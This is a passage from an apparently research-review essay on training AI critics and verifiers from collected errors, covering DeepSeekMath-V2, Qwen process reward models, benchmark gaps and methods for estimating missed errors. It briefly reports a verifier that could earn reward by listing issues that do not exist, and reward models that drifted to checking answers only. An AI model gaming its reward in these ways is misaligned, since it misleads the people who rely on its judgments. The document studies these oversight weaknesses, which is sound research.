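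Some errors may be visible only with the reference. The text itself contains no evidence of these errors, so a critic trained to report them might learn to guess. All three methods also need a reference, so they work only in domains where someone has already written one.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

Proofs often have no final answer to check against a key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier for proofs, starting with human judgements and later using none. The team collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs and had one of its models write and refine the proofs. Mathematicians scored a random sample: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The errors in this sample were natural, and no detector had selected them because the sampling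 was random.

The verifier reads a proof, lists the issues it finds and gives a score $s'$. During reinforcement learning it earned

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

where $s$ is the mathematician's score. This reward has a loophole. If a proof deserves 0, the verifier gets full reward for saying 0 even when the issue it lists doesn't exist. So mathematicians also scored the verifier's analyses, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed issues were real and justified the score. Its rating then multiplied the verifier's reward. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the measurement, so this isn't an independent check on how many invented issues remained.

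As the model that writes the proofs improved, its errors became harder to find, and the team replaced the mathematicians with computation:

1. The verifier analyses each proof $n$ times, independently.
2. For each analysis that reports an issue, the meta-verifier gives $m$ opinions, and the analysis counts as valid if a majority confirm it.
3. If at least $k$ valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis assigned, the proof gets that score.
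4. If no analysis finds a valid issue, the proof gets a 1.
5. Any other proof goes to a mathematician or out of the dataset.

This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks.

The third step drops disputed proofs that don't reach the threshold. These include proofs with a flaw that only one or two analyses find, and proofs that several valid analyses score 0.5 and a single stray one scores 0.

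Whether these steps catch more flaws depends on how often a single analysis finds a given flaw. The table uses invented settings, with $k = 3$, and assumes that the meta-verifier confirms every genuine find and that all analyses that find the flaw give the same score.

| Chance that one analysis finds the flaw | Analyses | Labelled flawed | Dropped | Labelled sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 21% | 60% | 19% |
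| 10% | 64 | 96% | 4% | under 1% |
| 1% | 16 | under 1% | 15% | 85% |
| 1% | 64 | 3% | 45% | 53% |
| 0% | any number | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With 64 analyses, a flaw that the verifier would usually miss in a single reading almost always enters the error set, and training can then teach the verifier to find it the first time. If each analysis has only a 1% chance of finding the flaw, extra analyses mostly move flawed proofs from "sound" to "dropped", which removes false labels without adding many new errors. If the chance is 0%, extra analyses don't help, and the flawed proof is used in training as an example of a sound one. The same happens if the verifier finds a real flaw but the meta-verifier consistently fails to recognize it.

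Some evidence suggests that few flaws in olympiad-style proofs belong in the last row. The team used up to 64 analyses per proof to guide a search for solutions, then had mathematicians assess the best proofs for 24 problems from three competitions. The proofs for the problems they counted as fully solved had passed all 64 analyses, and the model had typically identified the genuine issues in the other proofs itself. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and this kind of mathematics has established standards and plenty of training material.

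### The circularity argument

If each critic collects the errors used to train the next, the first critic's blind spots survive. The errors it never flags are left out of the error set, and the outputs that contain them may enter the correct set. The second critic learns to accept those outputs, then collects the data for the third. Each new critic still looks better when the previous critic's judgments are the standard. Using a critic from another company helps only to a limited extent, because models from different companies miss many of the same errors.

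Rajput and colleagues formalize a related argument for a model that learns to answer questions from the corrections a judge triggers. If $q_0$ is the model's initial error rate and $\beta_0$ is the share of those errors that the judge accepts, then the error rate that users see can't fall much below $q_0\beta_0$. With their figures for hard problems and GPT-4o mini, that floor is $0.39 \times 0.42$, or about 16% of answers. They couldn't test the floor, since fine-tuning on the corrections made every model they tried worse. But in one training run, the judge's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3% while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%, so a developer relying on the judge would have noticed little of the problem.

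The argument's weak point is its assumption that a critic can't learn to catch errors that the detector missed. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and found that the strong models gained more when the two made different mistakes. They attribute this to knowledge that the strong model has and the weaker one lacks. A critic trained on obvious algebra errors could likewise learn to check algebra in general, and so catch errors that the detector missed. Labeling those missed errors as correct makes this harder, as does similarity between the detector and the critic.

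The more practical reply to the circularity argument is that the detector can work under better conditions than the critic. DeepSeek's detector reads a proof many times, and the detectors in SCRIT and Mirror-Critique see a reference solution. A detector can also use tools, from a test suite to a proof assistant such as Lean, which can verify a proof once somebody has written it in Lean's formal language. Each method lets the detector find some errors that the critic would miss. Repeated reading helps when a single reading has a small but nonzero chance of catching the error, reference solutions when somebody has already solved the problem, and tools when a program can run or check the output. For a model-written legal argument or literature review, repeated reading may be the only option, and the circularity argument still mostly applies.

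### Keeping only what the current critic misses

Developers who worry about blind spots sometimes select in the opposite direction and look for errors that the current critic fails to catch. OpenAI's contractors did this with inserted bugs for CriticGPT. Shao and colleagues describe proofs whose issues the verifier may miss in a single attempt as valuable training data. If $r(x)$ is the critic's recall on errors of kind $x$, the share of kind $x$ in such a collection is proportional to

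$$p(x)\,e(x)\,\bigl(1 - r(x)\bigr).$$

The detection probability $e(x)$ still affects which errors are collected, because something other than the critic's single attempt has to establish that the output contains an error. In the first section's example of 1,000 errors, the critic would miss 48 of the 480 conspicuous errors collected and 36 of the 60 subtle ones. Keeping only the missed errors improves the set by raising the share of subtle errors from 11% to 43%, but the set still lacks the 100 errors the detector cannot find.

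More than half of the 84 misses are also conspicuous errors that the critic catches nine times in ten but happened to overlook. Keeping only errors that the critic misses three times in a row would remove nearly all of these and leave about 13 subtle errors to train on.

Wrong labels cause more trouble, because a good critic won't flag a sound answer that was mislabelled as an error. As the critic catches more real errors, these answers make up a larger share of its apparent misses. Suppose 5% of the collected errors are actually sound answers, and the critic flags 90% of real errors and 5% of sound answers. A third of the items it fails to flag are then mislabelled. If it flags 98% of real errors instead, that share rises to 71%.

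*When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) measured this effect in a model that answers questions about images. Of 100 audited failures, 37 had wrong labels, while in pairs of questions chosen without regard to the model's performance, the author's answers disagreed with the labels 16.6% of the time. Training on the failures without a further check lowered accuracy on a separately labelled test from 87.4% to 80.8%. Training on failures that a committee had approved gave an accuracy 11.6 points higher than training on the unchecked ones. The model trained on unchecked failures had apparently learned to ignore the image, since it did no better on negated questions with the image than without it.

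A collection of errors that the current critic missed also makes a poor test set on its own. The current critic scores zero on it by construction, so almost any replacement looks better, including one that no longer catches the obvious errors that the current critic reliably catches.

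## What critics trained on such data fail to catch

Answer keys, tests, reviewers and model judges all miss some kinds of error more than others. It doesn't follow that a critic trained on what they catch will miss the same kinds. The argument that it will has four steps:

1. Collections of natural errors are skewed towards errors that are easy to detect.
2. A critic becomes good at the kinds of error in its training data and stays weak on the rest.
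3. The errors missing from the data are the ones for which people most need a critic.
4. The usual tests of critics have the same gaps as the training data, so developers don't notice the weakness.

The skew is well established, but the other three steps could still fail. A critic that learned to check algebra from obvious mistakes would also catch some mistakes unlike any in its training data. CriticGPT's tendency to omit error types that were rare among its inserted bugs is evidence against such generalization, but it is only one case.

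### Three sources of labels

The most informative experiment on whether a critic's skill follows its data comes from the Qwen team at Alibaba. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained several process reward models, which score each step of a solution as right or wrong. All of them started from the same mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, and the labels came from different detectors:

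- For the Monte Carlo labels, the team applied the hard version of the method to 860,000 solutions, with eight continuations per step.
- For the judge labels, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read the same 860,000 solutions and checked each step.
- The human labels came from PRM800K, a public dataset in which people marked the steps of solutions to MATH problems. About 264,000 examples remained after the team removed overlaps with the test problems.

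The team also trained a model on 440,000 examples from Math-Shepherd, an older public dataset with Monte Carlo labels. The test was ProcessBench, where a critic has to name the first wrong step or say that there isn't one.

| Training labels | Examples | GSM8K: first errors located | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Sound Omni-MATH solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 46.4% | 18.9% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 95.0% |
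| Monte Carlo (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 62.3% | 35.2% | 12.7% | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 44.0% | 33.5% | 24.7% | 22.3% | 95.4% |
| Human | 264,000 | 53.1% | 48.0% | 35.7% | 29.8% | 86.3% |

A critic trained on 860,000 Monte Carlo labels located 62.3% of first errors on grade-school problems but 12.1% on Omni-MATH. A critic trained on less than a third as many human labels located 53.1% and 29.8%, respectively.

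Some of that decline occurs because errors in olympiad solutions are harder for any critic to find, whatever its training data. The scores of general models that the team prompted to act as critics give a rough measure of this effect. GPT-4o went from 70.0% on GSM8K to 45.2% on Omni-MATH, keeping about 65% of its score, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct kept 58%. The critic trained on human labels kept 56%, about what we would expect from difficulty alone. The critic trained on the team's Monte Carlo labels kept 19%, a ​drop too large to be explained by difficulty alone.

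This critic's other scores suggest that label noise is a large part of the explanation. It reported errors in almost half of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions, passing only 54.4% of them. A critic that had never seen certain errors would be expected to miss them, not to report errors that don't exist. Monte Carlo labelling should produce such false alarms on hard problems, because the model that writes the continuations often fails even from a correct step. But the critic trained on Math-Shepherd had the opposite fault, passing 95% of the error-free solutions and locating 4% of the errors.

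The experiment can't separate the two causes cleanly. PRM800K differs from the Qwen team's set in its problems and solutions as well as its labels. The comparison between Monte Carlo and judge labels is better because both cover the same solutions, but switching the labeller changes both which errors get labelled and how many labels are false. Zhang and colleagues didn't try a cleaner test, which would start with solutions that people had labelled carefully and train two critics on them, one after removing the errors that Monte Carlo labelling misses and the other after flipping a matching number of labels at random.

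Zhang and colleagues varied the rule for Monte Carlo labels. Instead of accepting a step if any of the eight continuations succeeded, they required progressively more of them to succeed. A stricter rule catches more of the errors from which a model can sometimes recover, but it also marks more correct steps on hard problems as wrong. Results got worse as the rule got stricter, which suggests that, at least here, the extra false alarms outweighed the benefit of catching more kinds of error.

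### What the consensus filter changed

The Qwen team's remedy was the consensus filter, which kept only the solutions on which Monte Carlo labelling and the model judge agreed, about 40% of the 860,000. The critic trained on these solutions did much better on ProcessBench than the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as the one trained on all the judge's labels.

This result doesn't quite fit the selection model, since requiring two detectors to agree should make the collection more skewed. The critic improved anyway, presumably because the filter removed so many false labels.

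A sharper test uses the solutions in ProcessBench that reach the right answer by a flawed route. There are 521 of them, 514 outside GSM8K, and they are exactly the errors that an answer key can't catch. Zhang and colleagues report how often each critic located the error in these solutions. Combining that with the scores for all flawed solutions gives approximate figures for the wrong-answer solutions too. For MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH together they are:

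| 7B critic | First errors located, wrong answer | First errors located, right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Math-Shepherd (Monte Carlo) | 11% | 4% |
| Trained on PRM800K (human) | 38% | 33% |
| Released Qwen model (consensus filter) | 60% | 56% |

The Math-Shepherd critic located errors about a third as often when the answer was right as when it was wrong. Monte Carlo labelling tends to mark such errors as correct steps, so this gap would be expected if a critic's skill depends on its training data. The critic trained on human labels shows a gap of only about five points, which may only mean that these errors are somewhat harder to spot.

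If the judge finds the error in a solution with the right answer, Monte Carlo labelling will usually disagree, and the filter then drops the solution. The training data should therefore contain few such errors, yet the released critic located them nearly as often as other errors. The filter did remove many of the flawed solutions that Monte Carlo labelling had marked as correct.

So the false "correct" labels probably did more damage than the lack of examples. If that holds elsewhere, a skewed collection is much less harmful once developers stop assuming that everything the detector passed is correct. This is an inference from a released product rather than a controlled comparison, since the model also drew on a larger pool of solutions. Mathematics may also be an unusually favorable case, because a false step that happens to lead to the right answer is often the same kind of mistake as one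 that leads to a wrong answer.

Critics trained on PRM800K or the Monte Carlo data also get almost no examples of what happens after a mistake, including a model noticing and repairing it. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* that PRM800K's annotators stopped at the first error in a solution. The Qwen team likewise deleted every step after the first one labelled wrong in the Monte Carlo data. ProcessBench can't reveal the resulting weakness because it tests only whether critics can find the first error.

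### Hard2Verify

ProcessBench contains solutions from models that were modest even by 2024 standards. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), Pandit, Xu and colleagues gave 80 recent olympiad-level problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total. Mathematicians, most with graduate training, labelled every step and marked 780 as incorrect. The labelling and review took over 500 hours.

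Scores on both benchmarks are the harmonic mean of the critic's accuracy on flawed work and its accuracy on sound work, so a critic that passes everything scores zero. On the task of finding the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the larger of the Qwen team's released models, fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on the other benchmark. GPT-5 scored 69.7. Weaker critics passed nearly every step. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5, and judging by its reported averages, it located the error in only about 1% of flawed solutions.

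It's tempting to read the drop from 78.3 to 37.3 as the price of training on easy errors. But at least three other things changed between the benchmarks. The problems are harder, and 78.5% of them are open-ended, so the critic often has no final answer to lean on. The solutions come from stronger models. And the grading is stricter, because a step fails if it relies on a result that the solution hasn't justified or stated properly. (Hard2Verify also fails every step that depends on an earlier mistake, though that rule can't affect the search for the first one.)

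Models not trained as critics fell just as far. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model of the same size and generation as the trained critic, dropped from 61.2 on ProcessBench to 16.4 on Hard2Verify. The trained critic led it by 17 points on ProcessBench and 21 on Hard2Verify, so the advantage from critic training persisted on much harder proofs, even though the critic's absolute score was poor. The comparison is crude, since one model outputs scores and the other answers a prompt, but it suggests that the big drop was mostly due to the harder proofs.

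The benchmark isolates the effect of stronger generators a little better, because all three models attempted problems from the same pool and had the same graders. As critics, all three found the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, easiest to catch. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble with Gemini's errors. A critic trained on the mistakes of last year's models will therefore have to catch harder ones in use, whatever detector its developers used.

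Strictness is harder to assess. Pandit and colleagues looked at cases where Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, disagreed with the graders. The critic accepted a solution that asserted a general identity after showing it at only a single point, and a proof by cases that skipped a case. Telling a critic to be tougher doesn't reliably fix this. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) reports that a prompt demanding maximum criticism, adapted for ProcessBench, failed to improve a Qwen3-8B reasoning model on Hard2Verify. Changing the task itself can help, though. GPT-5's score for finding the first error rose from 69.7 to 75.7 when it labelled every step instead of naming the first bad one.

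*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 2026 models by having them judge every step. GPT-5 had scored 85.8 on that task, so the new scores should be compared with that figure, not with its 69.7. With the original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, no better than GPT-5. With a more elaborate prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. Opus was usually right when it flagged a step as incorrect, but it missed 37.5% of the incorrect steps.

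Some of those misses are errors that the same model can catch in another run. Wang and colleagues also ran the open model gpt-oss-120b three times on each solution and had the three copies debate their findings. The score rose to 82.3, 13 points above the best single run, and almost all of the gain came from recall. When the researchers instead kept only the steps that a majority had flagged, recall fell to between 38% and 63%, depending on the panel.

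### How far skill transfers

The Qwen experiment also provides evidence that a critic can learn more than it is shown. All the human labels came from MATH, but the critic trained on them still did better than its rivals on the harder OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) computed a "critic vector" from grade-school problems and added it to models' internal activations. Every model tested then detected more errors on those same two olympiad sets, and subtracting the vector made detection worse. Models seem to use at least some of the same internal mechanisms to find errors in easy and hard mathematics.

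*When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) studies natural errors in which a model misquotes or misreads data in a table. Training a 4-billion-parameter critic on one model's answers to one set of questions raised its overall F1 from 69.5 to 78.2. The critic also improved on other table tasks and on other models' answers. A second critic, trained on synthetic errors, improved mainly on answers from the same model or to the same questions, and got worse on financial tables and on answers from a model that doesn't reason at length. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the synthetic data. Natural errors therefore transferred better, but misquoting a table is a narrow kind of mistake that a careful reader can check against the source.

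Transfer is less reliable between tasks that have less in common. The classifier in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) examines the model's computation as it writes a step, rather than the text. When trained on one type of task, it transferred poorly to others, and the researchers concluded that errors leave quite task-specific traces in the computation. Training on all the tasks together nearly closed the gap. On arithmetic, the combined classifier reached an AUROC of 90.5, against 92.5 for one trained on arithmetic alone. This supports collecting errors from a broad range of tasks, and it is mildly reassuring that training on different kinds of error together did little harm.

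Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, trained critics to say which of two solutions is correct, some on code and some on mathematics, and tested each kind on both. The paper is about a change to a reinforcement learning method, but its results also show how well critics transfer between domains. Assuming one test set per domain, a critic trained on code with the new method was right about mathematics 61.7% of the time, about the same as the 61.5% for a critic trained on mathematics. Transfer from mathematics to code was much worse, with the critic trained on mathematics scoring 47.2% on code, compared with 65.5% for the critic trained on code. Both critics started from Qwen3-8B, so they probably had some of their shared ability before training. A program can check the result in both domains, so the experiment doesn't show how well critics catch errors that automatic checks miss.

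The best available comparison for open-ended work involves question-answering models, not critics. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small base model on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies got mathematics problems and a reward for matching the answer key. Others got ordinary chat prompts and a reward from a model of human preferences. Both kinds of training improved scores on the MATH500 test by about the same amount, from 71.6% to 79.8% with mathematics and 79.2% with chat. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended conversation, mathematics training raised the win rate from 4.3% to 29.9%, while chat training raised it to 61.2%. A different model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many fields, reached only 30.3%.

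If critics behave the same way, training them on checkable errors would help with uncheckable ones up to a point, beyond which more checkable data wouldn't help. That is a large assumption, because finding a hidden flaw in a legal argument is a different skill from pleasing a judge. AlpacaEval measures which answer a judge prefers, and the chat reward came from a model trained on preferences, so chat training optimized for nearly the same thing the test measures. Yin and colleagues also found that the reward made little difference on mathematics prompts. It mattered more on prompts whose answers could differ in something besides the final result, which suggests that the choice of tasks limits what a better detector can add.

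### Whether the missing errors matter most

A critic is useful when it catches errors that existing checks miss. In the invented example of 1,000 errors, suppose that a human reviewer catches the same 540 errors as the detector and misses the other 460. The critic that scored higher on the collected errors would find 214 of those 460, while the lower-scoring critic would find 304. Even doubling a critic's recall on errors that reviewers already catch might not help them much.

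Omissions are a real example of a weakness that people and models share. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested both on chains of reasoning with planted contradictions, fabrications and missing premises, and both had the most trouble with missing premises. Part of the models' trouble came from the prompt. They detected 31% of the omissions with a generic prompt and 79% with one that listed the types of error to look for, while false alarms on sound chains stayed at 20%. The prompt made little difference for contradictions and fabrications. So a critic that scores low on a kind of error that is rare in its training data may still be able to find it if the prompt mentions it, although whoever writes the prompt has to know that this kind of error exists.

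Critics can also adopt the assumptions of the answer they are reviewing. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critics reviewed answers to puzzles and programming tasks. When they reached the right verdict, they had reworked the problem themselves in 95% to 100% of cases. When they endorsed a wrong answer, in 85% to 100% of cases they had accepted the answer's framing, such as its reading of the rule behind a puzzle, and checked the details against that. Hurried reviewers also miss mistakes in framing.

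Errors that are hard to detect aren't always important. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later disclosed an error. In one, the authors repaired a lemma and the main results stood. In another, the faulty lemma undermined the main result, and the authors wrote that they no longer knew whether it was true. Both errors had escaped the authors at first. Developers who want critics for oversight would need to weight errors by the harm they do, which the datasets described here mostly don't record. The errors missing from these datasets matter most when they are both hard to detect and harmful, and nobody knows what share of them are both.

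### Evaluations that hide the gap

Developers often evaluate process reward models with a best-of-$N$ test. A model writes several solutions to each problem, the reward model picks one, and the score is the share of picks with the right final answer. Zhang and colleagues ran this test with eight solutions per problem across seven test sets. The reward model trained on their Monte Carlo labels averaged 65.9%, the one trained on judge labels 65.3% and the one trained on human labels 64.9%. The order reversed on ProcessBench, where they averaged 40.1, 46.5 and 56.5 respectively.

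The reversal makes sense because a critic that marks down a bad argument with a right answer loses points on a test scored only by answers. The ranking is limited evidence, since the best-of-eight scores differ by a single point and the Math-Shepherd model did worst on both tests. But a developer who saw only the best-of-eight results would have had no reason to pay for human labels. None of the four models beat a majority vote among the eight solutions, which scored 66.2%.

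Optimising for best-of-$N$ may change what the critic does. Zhang and colleagues found that four public process reward models each gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. These models were meant to check reasoning but had largely come to check answers. Best-of-$N$ is a good test for someone who wants right answers, and developers still rely on tests like it. The headline results that Gan and colleagues report for their September 2026 model are gains in search, response selection and reinforcement learning, not in locating errors.

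An answer key can also make a good critic look bad. Wang and colleagues had a panel of models review 1,920 attempts at competition problems. The panel reported a defect in 372 of the 384 attempts with wrong answers, but also in 505 of the 1,536 with right answers. Scoring the panel against the answer key would count all 505 as false alarms, but no person checked them, so we don't know how many of those attempts contain real errors.

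Using a stronger model as the reference has its own problem, because an error that both the critic and the reference miss counts as agreement. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), GPT-5.4 agreed with 95.3% of the critiques from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a very old model that answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly. Across eight models, agreement ranged from 88% to 96%. These results fit the common view that finding a flaw is easier than producing a good answer, but they don't show which errors both the critic and GPT-5.4 missed.

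Pandit and colleagues avoid this by using human labels, and they too find that models check their own steps better than they write them. That comparison needs a small correction, because a model that approves everything it wrote will agree with the human labels on exactly the steps it got right. Its checking score will then equal its writing score without any skill at checking, so only the amount by which the checking score exceeds the writing score is evidence of skill.

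### Tests on errors that earlier checks missed

Few studies test critics directly on errors that simple checks missed. In mathematics, the 521 flawed solutions with right answers provide such a test, since checking against an answer key would miss their errors. The results depend heavily on the training data. Across all four problem sets combined, the critic trained on Math-Shepherd located 4% of these errors, the one trained on human labels 33%, and the larger released Qwen model 66%. Human annotators identified the errors, so the test leaves out any they missed.

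The errors in the mathematics papers are closer to ones that got past experts, since the papers' authors believed their proofs when they posted them. Barkallah and colleagues either prompted a model to list the errors in the whole paper, or first rewrote the paper as self-contained pieces, each with its own premises, conclusion and proof, and checked each piece separately. They ran each method eight times and pooled all the reported errors. With GPT-5.4 mini, rewriting worked better, but both methods missed roughly 40% of the 109 known errors. The same model missed only about 10% on Hard2Verify.

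Selection may explain some of the fourfold difference in misses. But research papers are also far longer than competition solutions, their mathematics is more specialised, and their errors were made by humans rather than a model. In one respect the test is probably too easy, because it includes only errors that somebody noticed and the authors chose to disclose.

Barkallah and colleagues also tested natural model errors at research level, using 16 AI-written proofs in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. One run of GPT-5.5 on the whole proof found 54% of them, and further runs added almost nothing. On Hard2Verify, repeated readings had recovered many of the errors that a single reading missed. On these proofs the model kept missing the same ones, which looks much more like a blind spot than chance oversight. Rewriting the proof first raised the share found to 66%, and to 71% with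 more runs. Each error accounts for about four percentage points, so the exact figures mean little. The researchers had also dropped proofs on which the referees disagreed, and these may well have contained the subtlest errors.

Barkallah and colleagues used prompted models rather than critics trained on collected errors, so their results show which errors are hard to catch but not whether skewed training data made them harder to catch. OpenAI's audit of "flawless" answers used a trained critic and found problems that raters had missed. The total number of problems in those answers is unknown, so the critic's recall can't be calculated.

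A proper test would train two critics on the same model outputs, one with errors from a cheap detector and one with errors from a thorough expert search, and then test both on errors that only the experts had found. Both training sets would need to be the same size and exclude outputs that the cheap detector passed, or false "correct" labels would confound the result again. The Qwen comparison has most of what this test requires, but its human labels cover different solutions from its Monte Carlo labels. None of these studies includes even an imperfect version of the test for law, medicine or literature reviews, where the expert search would be most expensive.

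## Estimating how many errors were missed, and of what kind

In the invented example of 1,000 errors, the detector missed 460. The developer sees only the 540 collected errors and 9,460 unflagged outputs. The developer can estimate the number and kinds of missed errors in four ways, the strongest of which is to reread some of the unflagged outputs.

### Random audits

In a random audit, experts check a random sample of the outputs that the detector passed, as thoroughly as the budget allows. Unlike in OpenAI's audit of "flawless" answers, every passed output has a known chance of selection, so the share of the sample with errors is an estimate of the share among all passed outputs.

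Suppose experts check 500 of the 9,460 passed outputs and find errors in 24, or 4.8%. That implies 454 missed errors, close to the true 460. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.3% to 7.0%, or roughly 310 to 670 missed errors. If the 540 collected errors are all genuine, the detector's recall is around 54%, but it could plausibly be from 45% to 64%.

The kinds of missed errors are harder to estimate from the sample than their total number. Of the 24 errors, about 6 would be conspicuous, 13 subtle and 5 of the kind that the detector can't catch. Five examples are enough to show that this last kind exists, but the 95% interval for the total number of such errors that the detector missed runs from about 30 to 220.

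The rarer the missed errors, the more outputs experts have to read:

| Share of passed outputs with an error | Outputs to check for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Outputs to check to find 50 on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50,000 |

Precise estimates take much more work. *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, calculates how many observations bring the upper confidence limit to within a tenth of the true rate. At 95% confidence, this requires 5,711 observations if the rate is 5% and 29,799 if it is 1%. Clinicians spent 29 minutes on each medical question in FindTheFlaws, and at that pace 29,799 observations would take over 14,000 hours.

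Errors may remain even when an audit finds none. If a sample of $n$ outputs contains no errors, the exact upper limit on the error rate is $1 - \alpha^{1/n}$, where $\alpha = 0.05$ for 95% confidence (*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the derivation). This is close to $3/n$, which medical researchers call the rule of three. A sample of 300 outputs with no errors is therefore consistent with an error rate of up to 1%, or about 95 errors in the pile. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that when a drug trial reports "no events", readers also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

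Lawyers face the same problem when they search millions of documents for those relevant to a case. They call the relevant share of the unreviewed documents "elusion". According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), some early projects estimated it from samples of 2,399 documents, which gives a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence in the worst case, when half of the documents are relevant. If 5% are relevant, the margin is about 0.9 points. For a million unreviewed model outputs with a 5% error rate, that would still be about 9,000 errors either way.

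*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) shows that a small sample can make recall look much higher than it is. In its example, a search returns 2,000 documents, 1,000 of them relevant, and misses 3,000 relevant documents among the 100,000 it doesn't return, so true recall is 25%. If an evaluator samples 100 documents from each group, the recall estimates average 31%. About one time in twenty, the sample of unreturned documents contains nothing relevant, and estimated recall is 100%. People who evaluate their own search therefore have an incentive to keep the sample small. Webber recommends reporting an interval for recall instead of a single figure.

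People can greatly overestimate how much of the relevant material a search has found. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) studied two lawyers defending a large corporate lawsuit with a database of almost 40,000 documents. Paralegals ran and revised searches until the lawyers believed they had at least 75% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron then mixed in random samples of documents that the searches hadn't returned, and the lawyers judged them without knowing where they came from. On average, the searches had found only 20% of the relevant documents. The lawyers had seen only what the searches returned, and 79% of that was relevant, so the system looked good. Similarly, a developer who sees only a detector's correct flags can't tell how many errors it missed.

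Even 20% was a maximum. Relevant documents usually made up less than 2% of the database, so Blair and Maron sampled only the parts they expected to be rich in them, and any relevant documents elsewhere went uncounted. A sample can concentrate on rich areas without ignoring the rest. Suppose a critic flags 1,000 of the 9,460 passed outputs, and half of the 460 missed errors are among them. Checking 250 flagged and 250 unflagged outputs would turn up about 64 errors, compared with about 24 in a random sample of 500. The estimated total would be no more precise, but the experts would have many more errors to sort into kinds.

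A lawyer can usually recognise a relevant document, but an expert who rereads a flawed answer may overlook the flaw again. Suppose the auditors recognise every conspicuous error, half of the subtle ones and none of the last kind. However many outputs they read, their estimate will settle near 240 missed errors when the true number is 460, and the detector's recall will appear to be 69% when it is 54%. An audit's estimate of missed errors is therefore a minimum, provided the auditors raise few false alarms.

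Audits also go out of date. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small hand-labelled set to estimate how often a model judge flags real failures and how often it raises false alarms. With those two rates, a developer can estimate the share of outputs that are wrong from the share the judge flags. But *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a judge's error rates can't in general be carried over from one agent to another. If a detector catches 54% of one model's errors but only 30% of the next model's, and the next model errs in 10% of its outputs, the detector will flag 3% of outputs. A developer who still assumed 54% would estimate an error rate of 5.6%. The paper recommends continuing to audit random samples, and reporting a range of possible values where the labelled examples don't cover the new agent.

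### Two detectors and their overlap

Capture-recapture needs no expert search of the pile. Petersen devised it in 1896 to count fish, and the idea is that a second catch will contain many fish from the first if the population is small. If one detector finds $n_1$ errors, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ are on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

The second detector should find the same share of the first one's errors, $m/n_1$, as of all errors, $n_2/N$. This holds if the second detector is as likely to find an error the first one found as an error the first one missed.

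The invented population does not meet that condition. Suppose two detectors each catch 80% of conspicuous errors, 20% of subtle ones and none of the last kind, and that their detections are independent within each kind.

| Kind of error | Errors made | Each detector finds | Both find | Neither finds | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 600 | 480 | 384 | 24 | 600 |
| Subtle | 300 | 60 | 12 | 192 | 300 |
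| Beyond both detectors | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | none |
| All together | 1,000 | 540 | 396 | 316 | 736 |

The estimate for all errors together is 736. The two detectors have found 684 different errors between them, so the developer would conclude that 52 remain, when the true number is 316. The estimate is too low because both detectors find the same errors easy. Most of each list is conspicuous errors, which the other detector usually catches too, so the overlap is large and the population looks small. On average,

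$$\frac{\hat N}{N} \approx \frac{\bar e_1 \bar e_2}{\bar e_1 \bar e_2 + \operatorname{Cov}(e_1, e_2)},$$

where $\bar e_1$ and $\bar e_2$ are the detectors' average detection probabilities and the covariance runs over all the errors made. Here both averages are 0.54 and the covariance is 0.104, which gives 0.736. Detectors with opposite strengths would have a negative covariance, and the estimate would be too high.

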